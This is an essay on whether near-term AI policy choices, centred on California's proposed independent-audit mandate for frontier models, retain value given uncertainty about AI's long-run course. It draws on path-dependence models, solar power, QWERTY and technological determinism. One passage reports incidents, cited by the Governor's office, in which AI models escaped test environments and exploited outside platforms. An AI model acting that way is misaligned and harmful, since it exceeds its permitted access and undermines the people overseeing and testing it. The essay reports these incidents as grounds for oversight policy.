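# Do near-term policy choices matter when the long-run course of AI is uncertain?

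## What does it take for a policy choice to keep its value?

A near-term policy choice is a decision about artificial intelligence (AI) by a government, company or international body that takes effect within about five years, including a decision not to act. The trajectory of AI is its long-run course and effects: what people build, in what order, who builds it, on what terms and with what result. Informed people disagree about that trajectory, by decades on some points, so it is fair to ask why a rule written for the AI of 2026 would still have any value in 2040.

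California faces such a choice at the end of 2026. SB 53, its law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), took effect in January. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States*, a survey of the new state rules. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom proposed going further. Under his plan, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Newsom wants the legislation within 30 days. He told the Sacramento Press Club that it will come "five, six months later" if he leaves it to the next administration, according to KALW's *Newsom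 lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026).

Newsom has little time left to write independent verification into law. Every pending bill lapsed on 30 November, the legislative expert Chris Micheli said in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). The new legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December and then recesses until 4 January, and Micheli thinks a special session before then is unlikely. Xavier Becerra becomes governor on 4 January, and he too has promised to write "independent verification" into law, as CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports. California is therefore probably deciding only how soon audits begin.

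A rule passed this winter could lose its value in several ways. Congress might override it. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from placing new substantive duties on AI developers in third-party auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). However, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has since proposed overriding only the weaker state laws. Other states might make the rule redundant. Illinois, for example, has already passed a law requiring annual independent compliance audits from 2028. AI systems in the 2030s might also differ so much from today's that an audit designed in 2026 would test nothing that matters.

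### Where the value comes from

Part of the policy's value would come immediately. Newsom's office cites dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If an auditor finds a hole in a developer's containment in 2027 and the developer closes it, people are better off, and nothing that happens in 2040 can undo that. How much they benefit depends heavily on the auditors. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The experts who advised Newsom want the state to license auditors and to revoke the licence of any who lose their independence.

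The rule might also change the trajectory. Suppose an auditor refuses to verify a plan to let AI systems design their own successors, and the developer postpones it by two years, during which someone works out how to supervise such systems. The delay would change the order in which the technologies arrive. The policy's value here depends on its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with the policy and what would have happened without it. If the developer would have postponed the plan anyway, the audit did not cause the change.

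A policy can also be valuable because it keeps choices open until people know more, which economists call option value. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench measures that do not work, while delay may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having developers disclose evidence about risks and giving officials means of checking it, so that later legislators can decide with more evidence. Newsom has also signed two laws that set up a framework for independent verification bodies and a registry of auditors. Neither law is the mandate he now wants, but both make a mandate easier to adopt in 2028 if the evidence supports one by then.

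Analysts can easily count the value of an option twice. A trained body of auditors has value in 2030 only because somebody may then use it to prevent a harm or alter the trajectory, so an analyst who counts that value as option value must not count it again elsewhere. Acting can also destroy options. Once companies have built their compliance departments around a detailed audit standard, replacing it is harder than introducing a standard where none exists.

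### Path dependence and lock-in

That last point is an example of path dependence, in which later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone differently. Newsom's advisers suggested that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting AI companies hire their own auditors. If the state starts with company-hired auditors, audit firms will build their business around those clients, and by 2032 both sides will have reasons to resist a change. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues similarly expect early decisions about which companies SB 53 covers, and how detailed those companies' frameworks must be, to shape how the state handles risk for years. Their prediction is reasonable, but the law has been in operation for less than a year, and nobody has yet been able to check it.

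Lock-in is a much stronger form of path dependence. The philosopher William MacAskill takes his definition of it from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. On their definition, a feature of the world locks in at a given moment if people could not tell beforehand how it would turn out in the long run, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-trivial probability afterwards.

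Under this definition, a lock-in event can be followed by further change. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power once someone has built superintelligent AI that does as its makers intend. The winner's form of government might change greatly over the following centuries, but the victory would still have settled a great deal. He concedes that the definition leaves open how much uncertainty is "notable" and how large a reduction is "significant". This vagueness matters little for an audit rule. Passing the rule is hardly a lock-in event on any reading, because a later legislature can repeal it, but the rule could be in force when such an event occurs.

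### Three conditions for a long-run effect

MacAskill responds to the objection that the effects of nearly all actions wash out, that is, fade until the long-run future is about what it would have been anyway. He says an action's effects can matter in the very long run only if they are path-dependent (they could easily have failed to occur), they last, and they change the expected value of the future in a direction that people can foresee.

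He counts effects as lasting only if they should, in expectation, persist for a meaningful fraction of the lifetime of civilisation. No statute on auditing will meet that standard. In May 2026, before a court had ruled on the challenges to its 2024 AI Act, Colorado replaced the act with a law based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the new law drops many of the safety and testing requirements.

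But a rule that is in force for only six years can have an effect that lasts for centuries if it changes how a lock-in event turns out during that time. The rule only has to last until the event. This argument depends on such events occurring and on policy being able to influence them. MacAskill thinks several are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now living, including the founding of institutions that AI systems enforce. People who think that history stays in flux will disagree.

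A policy's effect can meet the first two conditions and still give nobody a reason to act, because nobody can tell whether it will be good. Mandatory audits, for example, might make developers more careful at the decisive moment, but they might also certify an unsafe system as safe.

### Uncertain and constrained trajectories

People often conflate two reasons for thinking early AI policy is pointless. If AI's trajectory is uncertain, legislators do not know which future their policy will apply to. If the trajectory is constrained because physical limits and competition determine what people build, the policy may make no difference in any future.

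Stix and Maas (2021) discuss both doubts in *Bridging the Gap*, a paper on the division between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study its distant ones. They write that some of the second group may think today's issues will have no lasting consequences, or that much larger trends will outweigh them. Others may think that AI systems or the political setting will have changed so much that no one can yet write relevant policy, and that it is better to wait. Stix and Maas reply that present policy may stay relevant for longer than critics assume, and that present problems affect how vulnerable society will be to later ones. They present these replies as plausible but give no measurements to support them.

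A legislature that faces an uncertain trajectory can draft rules that work tolerably across many futures, or pay for information. These measures don't help if the trajectory is constrained, and then the only sensible reason for a policy is the good it does in the meantime. Neither condition implies the other. A trajectory can be fixed but unknown, as the size of an oil field is before anyone drills. The extent to which forecasters disagree therefore doesn't show whether the future is open to influence.

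### A worked example

Invented numbers make the structure visible. Suppose that legislators are considering a rule, and that at some point a decisive moment may come at which it matters whether the rule is in force. If they pass it now, the probability that it is in force at that moment is 70%. If they do not, the probability is 40%, because a later legislature may pass it. The probability that the rule makes a difference at that moment, given that it is in force, is 10%. The stakes are 100 units of value, and the benefit in the meantime is 1 unit. Write *b* for the benefit in the meantime, *p*₁ and *p*₀ for the probabilities that the rule is in force with and without action now, *q* for the probability that it then matters, and *S* for the stakes:

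$$V = b + (p_1 - p_0) \cdot q \cdot S = 1 + (0.7 - 0.4) \times 0.1 \times 100 = 1 + 3 = 4$$

The trajectory part is 3 and the total is 4. The example sets option value at zero, to keep the sum short.

The trajectory part is 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3 units. Using 0.7 instead of the 0.3 gap would give 7, which wrongly credits the present legislature with a rule that would quite often have existed anyway. The gap reflects the first two of MacAskill's conditions, since it shrinks if the rule would have come anyway or is unlikely to survive. Real figures for survival would have to come from the record of past laws. The third condition affects *S*. If the rule has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good at the decisive moment and a 40% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected stakes are 60 − 40 = 20. The trajectory part then falls to 0.6 and the total to 1.6, and at even odds the trajectory part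 would be zero.

The trajectory part also vanishes if the trajectory is fixed. The rule may still be in force at the decisive moment, but events take the same course with or without it, so *q* is zero and only the near-term benefit of 1 remains. Someone who gives even odds to a fixed trajectory should halve the trajectory part to 1.5, for a total of 2.5. Because the long-run stakes are so much larger than the near-term benefit, most of the rule's value still lies in the long run even for someone who moderately suspects that the trajectory is fixed. They would have to be nearly certain of it for that long-run value to disappear.

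### How wide the uncertainty is

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) give some idea of when a decisive moment might come. The best overview is *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked and revised. It defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. In early 2026, the central estimates from prediction markets and from models that extrapolate from computing power were in the 2030s. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier laboratories, expected AGI within one to four years. In the most recent large survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task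 and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Some of this spread comes from how the questions are worded. The last two dates come from the same survey but are 69 years apart because they answer different questions, and Sarma and colleagues note that changing the framing within a single definition can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. The estimates are also unstable. The 2047 median was 13 years earlier than the median from the survey a year before. Estimates have moved earlier across methods, which is some evidence for earlier dates, but too few forecasts have been resolved to show which method is reliable. Some disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same terms, since people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

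To add this spread of dates to the worked example, suppose the decisive moment is equally likely to come in 2029 or 2045. By 2029 later legislatures have had little time to catch up, so the rule has an 80% chance of being in force if legislators pass it now and a 30% chance if they do not. By 2045 the gap has narrowed, and the chances are 60% and 50%. The averages are 70% and 40%, as before. The trajectory part would be 5 if everyone knew the moment would come in 2029, and 1 if everyone knew it would come in 2045. When the date is unknown, it is 3. Uncertainty about the date is therefore no reason to treat the long-run value as zero, though it is a reason to pay for better forecasts.

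The date of AI's decisive moment matters more for some policy disputes than for others. One federal proposal would override state rules for three years. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Utah legislator Doug Fiefia's objection that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He may well be right if the decisive moment comes in 2029, because the override could cover it, but if it comes in 2045, a three-year override would have almost no effect on AI's long-run course.

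A forecast of AGI does not give the gap between *p*₁ and *p*₀. Sarma and colleagues give this as one reason why officials have made so little use of forecasts, since officials can learn little from the probability of an event about whether a given decision would change it. In California the gap depends on more local matters. If Becerra signs much the same audit rule next summer, then passing it this winter changes the odds mainly for events in the first half of 2027. The long-run case for Newsom's haste needs a further reason, such as a real chance that the later bill would fail or be weaker. Stix and Maas warned that such windows can close when political moods shift, making progress much harder. But the mood in December 2026 suggests that this window is not closing. Democrats have just won both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026)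 cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

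## How can a decision made now alter a long-run path?

A rule that California passes this winter can alter AI's long-run course only if something sustains its effects beyond the first few years. Two simple models from probability theory, both involving an urn of coloured balls, show how such effects can persist and how they can fade.

### Two urns

The mathematician George Pólya devised an urn model partly to study the spread of infectious disease. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, so each draw of a colour makes that colour more likely to be drawn next time. The share of red balls eventually settles, but nobody can predict where, because every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*).

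Suppose someone slips in an extra red ball before the first draw. The long-run effect is easy to work out, because the expected share of red in a Pólya urn never moves from its present value. If *r* of the *N* balls are red, the chance of drawing red is *r*/*N*, so the expected number of red balls after one draw is *r* + *r*/*N*. The urn now holds *N* + 1 balls, and

$$\frac{r + r/N}{N+1} = \frac{r}{N}$$

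The expected long-run share of red balls therefore equals the current share, so adding one red ball to an urn with one ball of each colour raises it from 1/2 to 2/3. Adding that ball when the urn holds 50 of each colour raises it only to 51/101, or about 50.5%. Reaching 2/3 from there would take 50 extra red balls.

An extra red ball at the start does not guarantee a red majority. If the urn starts with two red balls and one blue, red still finishes in the minority a quarter of the time. Legislators can likewise choose a good policy at the right moment and still not get the result they wanted, so a single outcome is weak evidence of whether they chose well.

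In the simplest version of Bernard Friedman's urn, by contrast, each drawn ball goes back with a new ball of the opposite colour. When red is ahead, red is drawn more often, so more blue is added, and red's share returns to 1/2 from any starting point. An extra red ball at the start again makes the share 2/3, but its effect fades, and the expected share is 50.01% by the time the urn holds 100 balls.

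Real processes probably mix the two. Alves and Rosales (2025), in *Friedman vs. Pólya*, study an urn in which each draw follows Friedman's rule (which in their version adds balls of both colours) with probability *p* and Pólya's rule otherwise. They prove that the share goes to 1/2 for any *p* above zero. This looks very discouraging for anyone who hopes to change the long run, since almost everything people do provokes some reaction.

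But the return can be extremely slow. When Alves and Rosales simulated 20 million draws with *p* at 0.05, the share seemed to gather around 1/2, but very slowly. Under the simpler opposite-colour rule, each draw multiplies the expected distance from 1/2 by 1 − 2*p*/(*N* + 1), so at *p* = 0.05 the urn must grow about a thousandfold before the distance halves. How many years that takes depends on how fast the balls arrive. An industry that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in ten years, while one that grows by 5% a year needs about 140.

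Different parts of AI plausibly resemble different urns. Programmers have spent nearly two decades writing software for Nvidia's chips, and each new program makes the chips more useful to the next buyer, just as drawing a red ball makes another red more likely. Political influence may behave more like Friedman's urn. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises two prominent scenarios of gradual human disempowerment because they include only feedback that reinforces the risks. He expects the spread of AI to provoke mobilisation and countermobilisation, which could slow or reverse it. His historical analogies make this plausible, but he does not estimate how strong the reaction would be, which determines whether an effect lasts five years or a century.

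Legislators can also change the rule for returning balls to the urn. For example, a law that let customers take their data and settings from one AI system to a rival would weaken the leading company's advantage. Such a law can change the result even in a Friedman-like process, but only while it is in force, whereas an extra ball in a Pólya urn keeps affecting the result without further action.

### Increasing returns to adoption

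A technology has increasing returns to adoption when it becomes more valuable to the next user as more people use it. Experience may improve it, or people may benefit from using what everyone else uses. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that chance events can then lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the best available. Ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily move the economy to another technology.

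Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces a numerical version of the model. Adopters arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. At the start, people who prefer A get a payoff of 10 from it and 8 from B, and people who prefer B get the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its payoff by 1 for everyone. At first people follow their own taste, so the lead shifts with the order in which they arrive. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who naturally prefer B get a higher payoff from A, so everyone chooses A from then on.

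In this model, government support for B helps only if it comes early enough. A lead of ten adoptions at the start raises B's chance of winning from 50% to 31/42, or about 74%. If A is already 40 ahead, the same ten adoptions change nothing, because A's remaining lead of 30 is enough to win. In the Pólya urn, by contrast, a ball added late still had a small effect.

Suppose instead that the government pays every adopter just enough to choose B, and stops once B can win unaided. This costs about 21 units of payoff in total if A and B start even, and about 726 if A leads by 100, because the government must then pay more people and pay each of them more.

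Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives hydroelectric power as an example of a technology that doesn't behave this way. Builders use the best dam sites first, so each further dam costs more, and the effects of early accidents average out. Parts of AI may resemble hydroelectric power. If companies crowd into the same few places with cheap electricity, they will bid up its price, and the next one to build a data centre will go elsewhere.

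A government could use increasing returns deliberately. If California and Illinois accepted the same format for safety tests, auditors would train on it and developers would build tools for it, giving a third state good reason to adopt it. The same process could lock states into a poor format just as firmly.

### Redirecting research

Policy can also change what people invent. Companies tend to do research where they already have knowledge and customers, so a few years of taxes or subsidies might redirect their work for much longer. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models this idea in a growing economy where firms produce goods from "dirty" and "clean" inputs. In the model, if the inputs substitute for each other well enough, the government can use temporary measures to push research towards the clean input, then withdraw them once that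 input is good enough to attract research on its own.

The best policy in the model combines a carbon tax with research subsidies. Delay is harmful because it lengthens the transition, during which growth is slow. An earlier version, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2009), adds a second group of countries and finds that regulation in the rich North alone may be enough to avoid disaster, again if the inputs are sufficiently substitutable. If that condition also holds for AI, this result is encouraging for a single state that regulates AI while its neighbours do not.

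*Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) tests the idea on cars, using patents from 80 countries to compare research on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles with research on internal combustion engines. Its 2012 draft concentrates on inventions that companies had patented in Europe, Japan and the United States, to exclude worthless patents. Companies had filed about 6,500 such patents for clean technologies and 18,500 for dirty ones since 1978.

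Aghion and colleagues used fuel prices as a proxy for a carbon tax. Fuel prices differ between countries mainly because fuel taxes do, and a rise in one country affects carmakers differently depending on how much they sell there. This let them compare companies while allowing for shocks that hit the whole world in a given year. Companies that faced higher fuel prices in their markets produced more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones. The effect on inventions that made ordinary engines more fuel-efficient was somewhere between the two.

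Companies that had done more clean research in the past did more of it later, and so did those whose inventors worked in countries with many clean patents. The same held for dirty research.

This is good evidence that a tax can redirect research and that research builds on itself, but weaker evidence that a temporary tax has a permanent effect. Fuel taxes rarely disappear, and Aghion and colleagues had to simulate further tax increases to find out what would let clean technology overtake dirty technology. Dirty technology also had the advantage of nearly three times as many past patents. A tax that was too low, or that ended too soon, might have left most research in dirty technology.

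The argument applies to technologies that are substitutes, but many AI safety measures are not. Two ways of training a model, one that leaves its reasoning open to inspection and one that hides it, are substitutes, so a temporary subsidy could help the first catch up and then spread unaided. Many safety measures, however, are additions to a model. A tool that detects deception does not replace the model it examines, so better tools will not draw research away from more powerful models, and a government that wants people to use the tools may have to keep requiring or paying for them. Differential technological development, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, will often need this kind of lasting support.

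### Solar power

Several of these mechanisms worked together in the growth of solar power. In 2000 Germany began guaranteeing the owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years. Demand grew quickly, and Chinese manufacturers, with help from their government, built large factories to meet it. The world had about 1 gigawatt of solar capacity in 2000 and passed 1,000 gigawatts in 2022. Over the same period the price of panels fell by more than 90%.

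Analysts summarise this history with a learning rate, the percentage by which the price falls each time cumulative capacity doubles. For solar panels, this rate has been roughly 20%. Growing from 1 gigawatt to 1,000 takes about ten doublings, so at that rate the price would fall by about 89% (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107).

Under this rule, an extra gigawatt of solar panels cuts the price by 20% when the world has only one, because it doubles the total, but by about 0.03% when the world has 1,000. Early support has a lasting effect only if the lower price persuades other people to buy panels they would not have bought at the old price, and their purchases lower the price again. If everyone else would have installed the same panels anyway, the early gigawatt leaves the world with 1,001 gigawatts in 2022 instead of 1,000, and the price is almost the same as it would have been. Early support probably did have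 a lasting effect on solar power, since people bought cheap panels in countries that had never subsidised them.

It is harder to say how much of the fall in solar panel costs to credit to policy. Price and capacity affect each other, so a learning rate cannot separate cause from effect. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik instead broke down the fall between 1980 and 2012 by cause. Public and private research contributed most, and after 2001 economies of scale were nearly as important. They credit policies that enlarged the market with a key role, because these gave companies a reason to do research and build bigger factories. Their breakdown does not show when panels would have become cheap if Germany had done nothing. Another country might have stepped in some years later, in which case the German law mostly made panels cheap sooner.

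If California required AI audits, they could become cheaper as auditors learned from each one, much as solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers gained experience. But that experience remained useful partly because a solar panel made in 2010 worked on much the same principle as one made in 2000. If AI changes so much that auditors have to start again, the savings will be small.

### Laws that create their own defenders

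The political scientist Paul Pierson applied the idea of increasing returns to legislation. A law may give some people money, jobs or rights, which they then organise to keep. Political scientists call this policy feedback. The usual example is Social Security, the American public pension system. It turned retired people into a large group with a direct interest in the programme, and politicians have been wary of cutting it ever since.

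An audit rule would also create defenders. Audit firms that would resist a change in who hires them would resist repeal even harder, because repeal would threaten their whole business. Auditors earn a fee whether or not they find anything, so they might fight hard for the requirement without caring much about its purpose, and resist any reform that made audits tougher.

Feedback can also weaken a law. A handful of rich companies pay for audits and will notice the expense, whereas most of the people an audit protects will never learn what it prevented. Legislators who want the rule to last would do well to give it other supporters, such as insurers that set premiums by audit results or hospitals that rely on those results when they buy AI systems.

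*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes regulation as a race between policymakers' learning and the industry's growing political strength. Policymakers mostly learn about a technology's harms by letting people use it, and the industry grows in the meantime. By the time they know which rules they want, the industry may be strong enough to block those rules. Its strength depends on how many votes its employees and suppliers can deliver, where those votes are, how much money it has, and how sympathetic the public is. Callander's warning example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

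The first companies in a market are also the first to acquire political influence, and they can shape the technology by lobbying for standards that suit their own approach. A newcomer with a different approach then risks being regulated out of business. It is safer to imitate the leaders and try to do the same thing better, which leaves other approaches unexplored. This is worse for users than ordinary increasing returns. When people adopt the most popular technology because experience has improved it, they benefit from the improvement, but they gain nothing when regulation shields it from competition.

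If Callander is right, a legislature that postpones a rule until it knows more may no longer have the votes to pass it. Acting early then matters more to whether a rule exists at the decisive moment than it would if political strength stayed constant.

However, he offers only an argument and one example in his chapter, and does not measure how fast an industry's influence grows. His own account also gives a reason for doubt, because he says politicians can ignore voters who do not base their vote on an issue, and the November exit poll suggests that AI now sways a great many votes. A larger industry has more money but also more opponents, as in Friedman's urn, and nobody yet knows which will matter more.

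Governments can strengthen their position in the race by building expertise. Callander suggests creating an agency for AI before a disaster makes one necessary, and asks how different American finance would look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the malpractice of the 2000s. He also thinks it matters whether lawyers, economists or engineers run the agency. That choice is likely to last, since people tend to recruit others like themselves and to notice the problems they were trained for. An agency of lawyers might become good at checking whether a company had followed its safety framework but remain poor at judging whether the framework made sense. Callander acknowledges that the agency could also end up serving the industry it regulates.

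### Standards and the early internet

Technical standards last because equipment has to fit together. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, a width Puffert traces to the coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. Stephenson used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many others. His rivals for that contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. The width has outlasted all of the original track and carriages because companies replaced them a few at a time, and each new carriage had to fit the old track. Spain chose a different width, and changing it would cost an estimated $5 billion.

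Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about the internet in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They say the internet's designers worked when networks served a small community whose members trusted one another, and optimised for computers working in isolation. The resulting conventions made a global network possible but also built in weaknesses that later governments had to live with.

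Computer security was a known problem early on. A 1976 article cited by Bommasani and colleagues counted 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and proposed ways to make systems safer. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant only to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself uncontrollably and compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but the weaknesses remained. As the internet went from a military project to a commercial network, many more parties had to agree on any change, and by 2002, according to Bommasani and colleagues, the flaws had in effect become locked in.

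The mechanism is convincing, and it also applies to AI. Bommasani and colleagues expect systems that now work alone to start interacting across networks. If developers agreed this year that every AI agent must identify the person or company responsible for it, they would have to change a few products. If they waited until millions of agents were dealing with one another anonymously, any agent that required identification would lose business to those that didn't, so the developers would all have to change at the same time.

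The internet case is weaker evidence for acting early in general. Bommasani and colleagues do not show that a secure design was practical in the 1970s, or that a more demanding network would have spread as it did. Their cost figures are also hard to reconcile. They write that the missed opportunity costs the United States millions of dollars a year, and then that consumers lose between 0.9% and 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. Neither figure measures how much of the loss a better early design would have prevented. Engineers also repaired a good deal later without replacing the internet's foundations. For example, most web traffic is now encrypted, although it travels over protocols that originally offered no encryption. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI differs from the internet because developers can test it in isolation and have more control over its deployment.

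### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that it became the standard largely by chance. Its designers had arranged the keys partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming, and that machine soon went out of use. But typing schools happened to teach touch-typing first on QWERTY machines, so offices bought QWERTY machines to suit trained typists, and new typists learned QWERTY because offices used it. By the time the supposedly superior Dvorak keyboard arrived in the 1930s, hardly anyone had a reason to switch.

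Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, challenged this account in 1990. Puffert reports that they showed the most dramatic evidence for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that found an advantage of 2% to 6% at most. They concluded that retraining typists could never have paid for itself. Puffert, who has defended the importance of path dependence in his own research, accepts that conclusion, though he cites an ergonomics expert who puts QWERTY's disadvantage at about 10%.

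In 1995 they extended their criticism to Arthur's model. They argued that if people can foresee that one technology will be better in the long run, its owner can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. A bad outcome should therefore persist only if nobody could have foreseen it, or if correcting it would cost more than the correction was worth. They knew of no proven case in which people could have avoided or corrected a bad outcome at an acceptable cost but did not.

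Liebowitz and Margolis's criticism weakens many popular stories, including the one in which the inferior VHS videotape beat the superior Betamax. They presented substantial evidence that Betamax was not better for ordinary consumers. Their criticism also applies to Arthur's assumption that nobody owns the competing technologies, since companies own most frontier models and can afford years of losses to win a market.

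Parts of David's argument survive Liebowitz and Margolis's criticism. Early events may still have determined which keyboard became standard, even if typists lost little as a result. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's evidence about the typing schools. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on rival keyboards, but did not show that any had done so in the years that mattered.

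In other cases, the cost was large. British railways kept using small, antiquated coal wagons until the mid-twentieth century. One historian estimates that larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. No company could gain much by replacing only its own wagons, and the law protected the collieries that owned many of the old ones. The small wagons went out of use after the government nationalised the railways and coal mines. Puffert notes that this case may still fail Liebowitz and Margolis's test, since no one has worked out what changing the ownership rules sooner would have cost.

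Civilian nuclear power may be another such case. Its dominant reactor design came from submarines, and governments hurried it into use during the Cold War to show that nuclear technology had peaceful purposes. Engineers then gained so much experience with it that it remained the sensible choice for new plants. There are scientific reasons to think other designs might have overtaken it with the same amount of work, but nobody did that work, so the claim is hard to test.

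The argument about foresight has a more basic limit when applied to AI policy. The owner of a better keyboard can profit from it because typists will pay for faster typing, but the owner of a safer AI system cannot charge everyone whom a rival's system might have harmed, since most of them are not its customers. The market could therefore settle on the system buyers prefer and still leave other people worse off, even if everyone foresaw the result and nobody made a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument gives no reason to expect companies to correct that on their own.

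## Is the course of technology already fixed?

If the market settles on AI systems that suit their buyers but harm other people, a government can help only if it can influence which technologies people build and how they use them. Technological determinists think it has very little influence, because physical constraints and competition, rather than deliberate choice, determine both. A determinist about AI would therefore set *q*, the probability that a rule makes a difference at the decisive moment, at zero.

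### The determinist case

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people will end up inventing much the same things, in much the same order and by much the same means, whatever anyone chooses now. They run Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

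Barnett and colleagues begin by noting that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method of smelting aluminium that the industry still uses. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought this was the normal pattern in science, and that a discovery with a single discoverer was the exception that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 existed only from about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

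Societies that had no contact also developed in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' civilisation had developed separately from his for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples irrigated their fields, laid out cities in grids, and lived under a monarch with a hereditary nobility and tax officials. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

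Barnett and colleagues also cite failed attempts at restraint. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. Governments have held back nuclear power, but Barnett and colleagues say this was easy because coal, oil and gas do the same job at a similar price. They expect restraint to fail when a technology offers a large, quick advantage that nothing else can supply.

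They think AI is such a technology. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They apply the same reasoning to nearly every job, and expect companies that replace workers to outcompete those that give workers better tools. They also expect that a country that refused AI would fall far behind.

The stream metaphor makes their position sound stronger than it is. Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, but argue that humanity cannot forgo it altogether. They oppose delay because they expect automation to bring medical cures and great wealth. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join Mechanize and "accelerate the inevitable".

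In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago responds to that invitation by arguing that people who truly believed an outcome was inevitable would not need to recruit anyone to bring it about. The objection fails because Barnett and colleagues can consistently believe that automation is coming and want it sooner. Both sides also have a commercial interest in the debate. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that works on behalf of individual users. These interests are a reason to check the evidence carefully, and the evidence for determinism has some large gaps.

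### What simultaneous discovery shows

Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that a single inventor is rarely indispensable. If Hall had died young, the world would still have had Héroult's process for making aluminium. Simultaneous discovery is much weaker evidence that policy doesn't matter, because simultaneous inventors usually work under the same conditions. Hall and Héroult both had access to recent chemistry and newly powerful electrical generators, and both could expect a patent. A government that changed those conditions would have affected both men.

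The jet engine is another of Barnett and colleagues' examples. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran an engine in 1937. But Whittle had patented his design in 1930, and the British Air Ministry took so little interest that he let the patent lapse in 1935 rather than pay a £5 fee. If the ministry had backed him from the start, Britain might have had jets some years earlier, although the metals of 1930 might not have withstood the heat.

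Their example of GPT-4 has a similar weakness, because computing power was only part of what OpenAI needed. Drago points out that Google chose to publish the design behind modern language models, and that donors who expected no return funded OpenAI when it was a charity. If Google and the donors had chosen otherwise, another company might have trained a similar model later, though nobody can say how much later.

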